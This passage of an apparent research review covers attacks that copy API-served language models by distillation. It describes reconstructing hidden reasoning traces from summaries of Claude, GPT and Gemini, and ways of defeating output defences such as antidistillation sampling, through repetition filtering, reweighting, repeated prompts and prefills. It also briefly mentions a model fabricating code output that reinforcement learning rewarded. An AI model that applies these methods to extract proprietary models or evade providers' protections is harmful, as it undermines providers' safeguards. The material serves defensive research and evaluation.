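The idea is that training towards the victim's answer also makes similar texts more likely, so a rising probability suggests similarity to the victim. If an update raises one answer from 1.0% to 1.3% and lowers the other from 2.0% to 1.8%, LoRD picks the first, even though the second is still more likely. The loss, before a final rescaling, is

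−[log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)] − clip[log p(y_v | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

where p is the probability that the replica gives to an answer and "clip" limits the size of the second term. Early on, when the positive answer falls short of set thresholds, LoRD uses the victim's answer in its place. Later, the victim's text enters the loss only through the clipped term. When Liang and colleagues removed that term, training did not converge.

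In most tests the victim was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the replica started as Llama-3-8B. The table gives accuracy for PIQA and BLEU-4 for the other tasks. BLEU-4 measures overlap between a model's output and a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Victim | Replica before | Plain distillation | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 64 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
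| German to English | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Database queries (WikiSQL) | 64 | 24.4 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| Summaries (TLDR) | 64 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

LoRD was usually slightly better than plain distillation. Sixteen examples are too few to teach a model Finnish, so most of the improvement under either method probably came from Llama learning to use skills it already had.

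The claim that LoRD needs fewer queries than plain distillation rests on a theoretical argument and an experiment. In theory, with a vocabulary of V tokens, plain distillation would need about V^(m+n) queries to cover every prompt of m tokens and every response of n tokens. LoRD would need only a constant times V^m, because the replica explores the possible responses itself. These formulas are of little use for predicting how many queries a real attack needs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. The replica's own answers also contain no new information about the victim. The experimental evidence is more useful. On PIQA, LoRD reached its best accuracy with about 87% fewer queries than plain distillation, but this is only one multiple-choice benchmark and the reduction may differ elsewhere.

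Liang and colleagues also claim that LoRD replicas inherit less of a watermark. The watermark they tested splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position and makes the victim pick green tokens more often than chance. A replica trained on the victim's text inherits some of this bias, and the owner can test for it. The researchers used Llama-3-70B as the victim because they could not control how a commercial model samples its tokens. In most settings, the statistical evidence of the watermark was weaker for LoRD than for plain distillation, as expected when the replica learns partly from its own wording. An owner with more text from the replica might still detect the watermark.

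None of the LoRD tests involved mathematics or long solutions. They show how a replica learns a task from a few examples, but indicate little about how well it would learn multi-step reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

If a program can check the answers to a set of problems, an attacker can train a model on them with reinforcement learning, without a victim. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks the final answers, and training makes solutions with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue that a capable attacker would distil a victim first and then continue with reinforcement learning. Earlier studies had measured the replica straight after distillation.

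They compared the two methods on eight base models, using the same questions. For all but the smallest, the teacher was Qwen2.5-14B-RL, a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The smallest learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The scores below are averages over GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 and Minerva Math. The last two come from the same collection of competition problems, so harder mathematics counts for two thirds of the average.

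| Base model | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | Not tested |
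| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | Not tested |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for seven of the eight models, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning was best for every model on which Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to test it. Distilling first added more than 6 points for Llama and Gemma but only 0.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen models, and a half-point gain could easily be noise in tests of this size.

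The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved problems by writing Python code and then making up the output, since it had no way to run the code. The made-up output was often right, so reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

Which of the two methods works better on its own also depends on the training recipe. Javaheri and colleagues compared three existing models built on Qwen2.5-32B. One trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6% and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.4%, but another trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy. The choice of teacher can matter even more. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the newer Qwen3-14B, its average fell to 54.4%, well below its score before distillation. The tests cut off responses at 2,048 tokens,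 and the score probably fell because the student had learned to write solutions too long to finish within that limit.

An attacker who plans to use both distillation and reinforcement learning needs to know whether distillation gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, not which method is better alone.

### One attempt and many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt is called pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which for a question that the model solves with probability p on each attempt is

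1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test of two questions, Model A solves each question 30% of the time, while Model B solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. Model B has the better pass@1, 40% against 30%. With ten attempts per question, Model A reaches 97%, while Model B reaches only 50% and can't improve with more attempts.

Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question from versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B, and calculated pass@k for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k. Distillation therefore let the replica solve more problems at least occasionally, while reinforcement learning made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

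Distillation can help the later reinforcement learning stage because there is nothing to reinforce until the model finds a correct solution. If a model solves a question 0.1% of the time and writes eight solutions, it has a 0.8% chance of getting at least one right. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 34%. The replica still fails on 19 attempts out of 20, so a pass@1 test straight after distillation would show little of the improvement.

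### Mode-covering and mode-seeking training

The two methods also push the replica's probabilities in different directions. Write q for the teacher's distribution and p for the student's. Distillation minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q · log(q / p)

which becomes very large if the student almost rules out something that the teacher often does. Reversing the roles gives

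D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

which instead penalises the student for doing things that the teacher almost never does. Suppose that a teacher uses two correct methods equally often and almost never makes a certain mistake. A small student may be unable to copy this exactly and have to settle for something like one of the two options below.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Mistake | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
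|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The forward divergence favours the broad student, which can use both methods but makes the mistake a fifth of the time. This is called mode-covering behaviour, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The reverse divergence favours the narrow student, which is right 99% of the time but has almost lost the second method. This is called mode-seeking behaviour. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the two divergences in the same way and adds that the forward divergence is especially hard on students with little capacity.

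Text-only distillation has the same mode-covering tendency, since it estimates the same loss from samples. Javaheri and colleagues connect reinforcement learning with the reverse divergence. Let r be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that training maximises the expected reward plus β times the entropy H(p), a measure of how varied the solutions are. Define an ideal teacher q* that gives each solution a probability proportional to e^(r/β). Then

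D(p ‖ q*) = −(1/β) · E_p[r] − H(p) + log Z

where E_p[r] is the student's expected reward and Z is a constant that makes the ideal teacher's probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying by β shows that minimising this divergence is the same as maximising E_p[r] + β · H(p). As β shrinks, the ideal teacher comes to spread its probability evenly over the correct solutions and give wrong ones none.

So distillation can give the replica a wide range of methods along with some mistakes, and reinforcement learning can then remove many of the mistakes. The theory doesn't prove that this happens in practice, because it compares reinforcement learning with a perfect teacher and doesn't account for whether training finds the best solution. Javaheri and colleagues also call their explanation of the pass@k results speculative.

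A real victim model also makes mistakes as a teacher. Zhan and colleagues found that, in mathematics, a teacher's probabilities favoured a solution with a wrong final answer over one with the right answer for 22% to 39% of prompts, depending on the models and the test. A program that checks final answers corrects such errors, but it can still reward faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

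### Rebuilding traces from summaries

Large providers return at most a summary of the reasoning trace, but a rough reconstruction of the trace may be enough if distillation only has to provide a starting point. Javaheri and colleagues tested this first on an open victim model, whose full traces were available for comparison.

Qwen2.5-14B-RL was again the teacher, and the replica was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. A third model summarised each of the teacher's solutions, describing every step and giving the main results but leaving out the full derivations. The researchers then had an "expander" write out a complete solution from the question and summary. The expander was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small public model used without further training. The researchers trained the replica on these rebuilt solutions, which did not have to match the originals, and then with reinforcement learning.

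| Replica's training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, distillation only | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, distillation only | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
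| Rebuilt traces, second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Right after distillation, the rebuilt traces gave worse results than full traces on all three tests. After reinforcement learning, the replicas were within 2 points of each other on the two harder tests. On GSM8K, the rebuilt traces remained 12 points behind and did worse than using no traces. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this was because the training questions covered easy problems poorly. A second round on harder questions removed the gap on GSM8K but opened gaps of about 2 to 3 points on the other tests.

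Two further tests show that the benefit depended on both the information in the summaries and its expansion into full solutions. When the expander solved the questions without seeing any summaries, training on its solutions gave no advantage after reinforcement learning. Training directly on the summaries gave no advantage either.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini

Javaheri and colleagues then applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using the answers and summaries that the APIs return. For Claude and GPT, they could compare the results with training on full traces, because researchers have extracted full hidden traces from some commercial models. The table gives the scores for those full traces, with the open teacher for comparison.

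| Source of full traces | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, distillation only | 33.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, distillation only | 35.0% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, then reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-RL, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

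After reinforcement learning, replicas trained on rebuilt traces performed about as well on the harder tests as those trained on full traces, for both Claude and GPT. On GSM8K, rebuilt traces gave better results than full ones for Claude and somewhat worse results for GPT. Javaheri and colleagues had no full traces for Gemini, so they could not measure how much protection its summaries gave. They infer from the other results that the method would probably work on Gemini too.

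The last row of the table shows that replicas trained on full traces from Claude and GPT were no better than those trained on output from a free model with 14 billion parameters. Replicas this small apparently could not benefit from a stronger victim, so the experiment can't show how much of a strong model's ability an attacker could copy.

The traces were also very short, with a median of 175 reasoning tokens per question, presumably because the questions were easy for Claude. Its summary for the fruit problem contains the whole calculation, from 7! / (3! × 2! × 2!) to 210. A summary can preserve nearly all of such brief reasoning. If a model reasoned for tens of thousands of tokens, its summary would leave much more for an expander to fill in.

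The main finding about summaries also rests on one base model. Qwen2.5 students performed the same after reinforcement learning whether they had first learned from full traces, rebuilt traces or none. The small public models Gemma 2B and Falcon3-3B performed too poorly before reinforcement learning to be useful.

All the replicas that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues left out the providers' most capable models for safety reasons and because they could not afford to train larger replicas. They expect the method to work for programming agents too, but did not test this. Some of the campaigns that providers have reported targeted such agents. Tasks without checkable answers, such as legal advice, would need a different form of reinforcement learning.

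### Training a model to expand summaries

Zhang and colleagues train an expander for their method, Trace Inversion. They collect full traces from an open reasoning model, summarise them in the style of the victim's summaries, and fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B to recover each trace from the question, answer and summary. They then apply this expander to the victim's output and train a replica on the result, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

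In the more realistic version of the attack, the open model is much weaker than the victim. Zhang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and all the expanders in the next table learned from its traces.

| Victim | Replica's training data | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, JEEBench | Llama-3.1-8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
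| None | The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| R1 | Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1 | Traces rebuilt from answers only | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Summaries and answers as returned | 19.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Traces rebuilt from summaries and answers | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |

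Training directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries worked very badly. One published example suggests why. The summary contains a plan to compute two vectors and solve the resulting equations, but no calculations. A replica that imitates this style may learn to describe steps without carrying them out.

Training on summaries and answers cut Llama's MATH500 score from 42.1% to 16.4%. Training on rebuilt traces, using an expander trained on R1's own traces, raised it to 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gap between 16.4% and 52.4%, which makes the attack look stronger than it was, since it improved the original Llama by about 10 points. Training Llama on R1's freely available traces, without querying GPT-5.4 mini at all, gave 59.6%.

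The method helps an attacker more if they can make many queries or if their best open model is weak. Increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%, and 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. The gains did not extend to programming. Llama's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 13.1% to 8.8% after training on traces rebuilt from R1's output, and to 9.8% after training on R1's real traces.

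R1's real traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, so these experiments are a better test of long reasoning than those with Claude. Even the weakly trained expander produced traces of about 5,000 tokens that shared many words with the originals. But the weak model had learned from R1's output, which may have made R1's traces unusually easy to imitate.

In this test, removing the summaries lowered the replicas' scores by 5 to 8 points. With traces rebuilt from R1's answers alone, both replicas scored close to where they had started or worse. Zhang and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to these replicas, so it is unknown whether the summaries would still have mattered afterwards.

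## How the assumed attacker decides whether an output defence works

A provider can return a full reasoning trace instead of a summary, but alter its wording so that honest users still get the right answer while a replica trained on the text learns less. Published tests of such output defences reach very different conclusions, mostly because they assume different attackers.

### Antidistillation sampling

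Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, make the victim favour tokens that would harm a model trained on them. The owner can't know which model an attacker will train, so a small public model, the proxy, stands in for it. The method then works as follows:

1. The owner chooses a set of problems and computes the proxy's loss on them, ℓ(θ), where θ stands for the proxy's weights. The gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ) is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise this loss fastest.
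2. The owner saves a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number. This copy is slightly worse at the problems.
3. Before the victim produces each token, both copies process the text so far. Every candidate token k gets the score Δ(k) = [log p(k; θ + εg) − log p(k; θ)] / ε, where p is the proxy's probability.
4. The software samples the next token with probability proportional to q(k)^(1/τ) · e^(λΔ(k)), where q is the victim's probability, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence.

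A positive score means that the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the original does, and that training on the token would raise the loss. A small training step on token k moves the weights along ∇log p(k), which changes the loss in proportion to ∇ℓ · ∇log p(k). This product is also the rate at which log p(k) changes when the weights move along g, and step 3 estimates that rate. Computing the product directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, whereas step 3 takes two runs of the proxy.

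This made-up example uses three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1. In the last two columns, the victim is more certain of the next token.

| Token | Score | Victim | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | Confident victim | Confident victim, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10 | 90% | 67% | 16% | 99% | 96% |
| Alternative | 0 | 9% | 18% | 12% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Nonsense | 20 | 1% | 15% | 72% | 0.1% | 2% |

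Doubling the strength turns nonsense into the most likely choice, but the weaker setting hardly affects the confident victim.

Savani and colleagues tested the defence with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the victim, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the replica. The defence worked even though the proxy and replica came from different model families. It left the replica worse than before distillation, while the victim was still 70% accurate. Raising the temperature enough to make the traces equally useless for distillation reduced the victim's accuracy to 20%.

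This protection causes more errors, longer waits and less readable traces for honest users. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, found that the defence lowered the victim's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 71.7%, which triples the number of mistakes. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found that generation took 2.9 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

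In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, the question is how much a painter earned from his pictures. The trace repeats the word "fiber" and then claims that the model can only handle a certain kind of software request. A complete, correct worked solution follows the trace. An attacker who deleted the nonsense could still have trained on that solution.

### Retraining the victim and rewriting its traces

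Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the victim's weights. They retrain only the output matrix, W, to minimise

task loss − λ · (average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim and several proxies)

The first term keeps the victim accurate, and the second pushes its wording away from what small models would predict. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but its text makes clear that training should increase the divergence.) The second term applies only to the reasoning tokens, to leave the final answer intact. The trained victim runs as fast as before.

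Li, Pan and colleagues rewrite each trace after it is finished, without changing the victim model. In their method, SGRE, a small model reduces the trace to abstract steps and records which steps depend on which. A program then merges some of the steps, and the victim writes up the result in dense, formal prose that omits the detailed derivations. The final answer stays the same. They compared the three defences using the same victim as Savani and colleagues, with Llama-3.2-3B as the replica. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

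| Accuracy | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | SGRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, victim | 90.7% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, replica | 66.3% | 28.4% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| MATH, victim | 73.2% | 56.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| MATH, replica | 15.7% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 8.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, victim | 50.8% | 33.8% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, replica | 30.1% | 19.4% | 24.3% | 9.0% |

The DOGe paper had reported a catastrophic loss for replicas, but here the defence lowered the replica's score by less than 5 points on GSM8K and less than 1 point on MATH.

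SGRE harms the replica most and leaves the victim's accuracy unchanged, so it looks far better than the other two. But accuracy doesn't measure what honest users lose when they read a trace to check the working, which SGRE is designed to leave out. SGRE also roughly doubles the processing time. The attacker in this comparison trained the replica on the traces as received. An SGRE trace is close to a summary, and attackers can expand summaries into usable solutions, so the table is little evidence of how SGRE would fare against an attacker who tried that.

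### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about an output defence is meaningless unless it specifies the attacker. They describe an attacker by three things.

The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls to the victim model. The data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Earlier studies treated the two as one number because they sent every prompt once. But good prompts are hard to write in bulk, while sending an old prompt again costs only the price of a call. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 calls can send every prompt twice, or send the easy ones once and the hard ones several times. With fewer calls than prompts, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send.

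The interface profile, P, describes what the attacker can send to the API (a system prompt, sampling settings, earlier turns of a conversation), what the provider does to the output before returning it (filtering, cutting, summarising) and what the API returns (text, log-probabilities, tool calls). Some APIs also accept a prefill, which is text that the victim's response must begin with.

Everything the attacker does on their own machines is free in this framework, since the provider can't restrict it.

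### The test on 5,231 problems

Libon and colleagues then varied the attacker and kept the defence fixed. They used antidistillation sampling with the same three models as Savani and colleagues and 5,231 GSM8K problems, 70% of the training set. They focused on five defence strengths that left the victim with at least 70% accuracy. At the highest strengths, the victim lost about 20 points, and in the original evaluation the replica's accuracy fell by about 40%.

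| Attacker | Calls | Replica's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the traces as they arrive | 5,231 | About 40% lower at the highest of the five strengths |
| Deletes repeated text first | 5,231 | Above its starting point at all five strengths |
| Also repeats failed prompts | 10,462 or more | Almost fully recovered at the three lowest strengths |
| Also uses a one-word prefill | Up to 20,924 | Almost fully recovered at all five strengths |

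An attacker can delete repetitions without extra calls or knowledge of the defence. This works because the altered sampling often makes the victim repeat itself until the response reaches its maximum length. When another language model also picked out the noisy tokens, the replica's loss became roughly equal to the victim's. Discarding traces with wrong answers made little difference, and removing improbable tokens after deleting the repetitions made the replica worse.

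When the attacker had only 5,231 calls, repeating failed prompts added almost nothing, because each repeat used a call that could have gone to a new problem. Repeating them became useful once the attacker had calls to spare. Even then, the defence doubles what the attacker pays, but that may not matter much when calls are cheap.

A prefill of a single ordinary word raised the replica's accuracy by about 5 points at every query budget. Libon and colleagues traced the effect to the victim's confidence. Once the first word is fixed, the victim is more confident about the words that follow, so the same scores change fewer of its choices, as with the confident victim in the example above. This result applies only to APIs that accept a prefill, such as DeepSeek's. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

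The study covers one defence, one replica and one set of easy mathematics problems. That is enough to refute a general claim that antidistillation sampling stops distillation, but recovery rates may be quite different on harder tasks. Libon and colleagues also gave the attacker the full altered traces and did not test the defence behind an API that summarises traces.

### How many calls to allow

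An assumed attacker with unlimited calls can easily defeat a defence, so Libon and colleagues propose setting the number of calls by a "matched-utility budget". The defence makes the victim model fail more often, and honest users who need a correct answer will ask again. The attacker should be allowed at least as many attempts as these users get. If honest users need 1.5 tries per correct answer, the attacker gets 1.5 calls per prompt, or about 7,847 calls for the 5,231 problems.

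The number of tries users need depends on more than the victim's average accuracy. Suppose the victim solves half of the problems on every attempt and each of the others on half of its attempts. Its accuracy is 75%, and users need (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 tries on average. If it solved every problem on 75% of attempts, they would need 1.33.

A stronger defence causes more failures and so gives the attacker a larger budget. At the higher strengths of the five, this budget let the replica recover almost completely, although Libon and colleagues interpolated these results from the fixed budgets they had tested. They also left out problems that the victim failed 16 times in a row, so the true budget would be even larger.

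The argument assumes that people can tell when an answer is wrong. The simulated attacker could, because GSM8K comes with an answer key. A programmer whose code fails its tests will also notice and try again. But someone who asks a medical question may believe the wrong answer, and an attacker without an answer key would not know which medical prompts to repeat. The matched-utility budget therefore suits tasks with checkable answers much better than other tasks.

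### A replica that chooses what to learn from

Allouah and colleagues give their attacker no extra calls, prompts or channels. When training the replica, the attacker can only choose how much weight to put on each trace it already has.

They describe the contest as a game. Write q for the victim's original distribution over responses, r for the one it releases, s for the one the replica effectively trains on, and v for the training value of a response. The owner and the attacker then play

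min over r, max over s, of E_s[v]

where r must stay close to q, so that honest users still get good answers, and s must stay close to r, because the attacker can only reweight what the victim released. Closeness here means a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Against a fixed opponent, each side has a simple best response:

- the attacker sets s proportional to r · e^(ηv)
- the owner sets r proportional to q · e^(−λv)

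η and λ depend on how far each side may move. If v measures how much a training step on the response would lower the replica's loss, the owner's rule is essentially antidistillation sampling. The attacker's rule uses the same measure in the opposite direction. With η = 1, a trace with a value of 2 gets 95% of the weight and one with a value of −1 gets 5%. In practice, a trace that ends up repeating one word gets very little weight. The attacker needs a separate set of solved problems to calculate these values.

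The framework also led Allouah and colleagues to Product-of-Experts, a defence that takes less compute and needs no gradients. It samples each token with probability proportional to q^(1−γ) · p^γ, where q is the victim's probability, p is the proxy's, and γ sets the mix. This reduces the chance of producing text that is much more likely under the victim than under a small model.

| Test and defence | Victim | Ordinary replica | Adaptive replica | Generation time |
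|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary replica's score by 23 points but the adaptive replica's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the victim's. Product-of-Experts did slightly better than antidistillation sampling, but the difference is within the noise of three training runs. The clearer advantages of Product-of-Experts are speed and readability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, rated its traces as easier to check, and a human rater who scored 30 traces mostly agreed.

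Simple filtering also helped the replica, but less than reweighting did. A real attacker could combine reweighting with more calls or with rewriting, so Allouah and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit on what leaks.

### The same defence after reinforcement learning

An attacker with an answer key can also continue training with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still harms the copied model after this training. The low, mild and high strengths in the table cut the victim's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. Scores are averages over GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500.

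| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, distilled | Qwen2.5-0.5B, then reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, distilled | Llama-3.2-3B, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low strength | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild strength | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High strength | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

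The mild defence lowered the Qwen replica's score by 7 points after distillation but did not lower it after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests without reinforcement learning can give a false sense of security. But the Qwen replica reached 40.3% without distillation, and undefended traces raised that by only 0.3 points, so there was almost no benefit for the defence to remove.

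The Llama results suggest the opposite. At low strength, the defended replica trailed the undefended one by 1.4 points after distillation and by 5.6 points after reinforcement learning. Both defended replicas also finished below the 24.3% for reinforcement learning alone, though that baseline may not be fair because its scores match those from an earlier experiment with easier training questions. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the replica may simply have had a worse teacher. In either case, both the attacker and honest users end up with a worse model.

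The case against antidistillation sampling therefore rests more on Libon and Allouah's results than on reinforcement learning. A separate objection is that the defence makes the victim less accurate. In the Llama experiment, the replica got noticeably worse only after the victim had lost a tenth of its accuracy, and Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept that loss.

### The defenders' replies

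Researchers who design output defences have largely accepted that antidistillation sampling is too easy to spot. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that about 59% of an average trace under this defence had no meaningful content, so an attacker can filter it easily. They argue that a defence should limit both how visible its changes are and how much the replica learns.

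Hartman and colleagues' own method, TARS, deletes sentences from finished traces. It looks for sentences that receive unusually high attention from later parts of the trace, and starts by removing those that express doubt, make a plan or check a result. The victim's answers don't change, but replicas trained on the shortened traces did worse as TARS deleted more sentences. The researchers also simulated an attacker who repeats each prompt and keeps the longest response. This didn't help against TARS, but repeating prompts and filtering for repetitions clearly weakened antidistillation sampling.

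The deletions also lower the quality of the trace. The next table gives a language-model judge's score for coherence, fluency and completeness, and the trace's perplexity relative to the original.

| Sentences removed, at most | MATH, judge's score | MATH, perplexity | GSM8K, judge's score | GSM8K, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 1.0 | 4.89 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 1.2 | 4.68 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 3.32 | 1.7 | 1.73 | 3.3 |
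| 30 | 2.56 | 2.8 | 1.06 | 6.8 |

Removing five sentences is hard to notice, but removing fifteen from a short GSM8K trace ruins it. TARS is easier to detect by perplexity than antidistillation sampling. The perplexity ratio for antidistillation sampling never rose above 1.07, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. The simulated attackers also didn't try the most obvious countermeasure, having a language model write the missing sentences back in.

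*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls for tests of these defences to score the fluency of the traces as well as the correctness of the answers. Under antidistillation sampling, a victim model may switch to another language in the middle of an English problem and still give the correct answer, so a test that counts only correct answers misses this damage.

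Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to single responses can succeed, because a mathematician who asks for a proof and an attacker who wants to train on it send the same prompt, and leaving steps out of the proof harms both. They make an exception for narrow subjects such as cybersecurity, where a provider may reasonably refuse to answer at all. They see more promise in defences based on analysing many queries together.

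Some providers already alter what their models return. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revealed that the API added fake tool definitions to some sessions and summarised the reasoning between tool calls.

Under Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, an attack succeeds only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on agentic tests of programming, cyber-offence or biology. These tasks are much closer to what providers worry about than school mathematics is. But the transcript count doesn't separate new prompts from repeated ones, and the basic attack on 5,231 problems would fall short of it however well the attack worked. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic also measured its replicas straight after distillation, with no reinforcement learning.

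## Which threat models fit models served by API

Someone trying to copy the model behind a chat service such as Claude or ChatGPT sees the same text and tool calls as any customer. Much of the research on extraction assumes an attacker who sees far more. The table matches published attacks to the services that expose the information each attack requires.

| Service | What an outsider can observe | Attacks that fit |
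|---|---|---|
| Partly open model on the customer's own machine | Weights of the open part, vectors leaving the hidden part, outputs | FT-closed, FT-all, representation matching |
| Embedding API | One vector for each text | Representation matching against the whole model |
| Hosted fine-tune of a public model | Answers, sometimes class probabilities, perhaps the identity of the base model | Fine-tuning a public model on the victim's answers, or solving for a private last layer |
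| Text API with log-probabilities | Text and the probabilities of a few tokens | Estimating the model's width or recovering its last layer |
| Frontier chat or agent API | Text, tool calls and at most a reasoning summary | Text-only distillation |

An attacker can't run FT-closed against a text API, because the API exposes no open part of the model to freeze. Huang and colleagues' results on which layers to hide are therefore relevant to an owner who installs a partly locked model at a hospital, but they don't show how well an API protects GPT or Claude.

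The threat models fit embedding APIs most closely, since Tamber and colleagues attacked two commercial services. They fit hosted fine-tunes less well. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues solved equations to copy classifiers that returned class probabilities, while a fine-tuned chat model usually returns only text. Starting from a strong public model helps the attacker in both cases.

### What fine-tuning access would add

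A fine-tuning API gives the customer some influence over the victim model's answers beyond what they can achieve through the prompt. It may also reveal a little about the model's probabilities. If the provider reports the training loss, the customer learns the average −log p over their own examples, even when the API returns no log-probabilities for ordinary answers.

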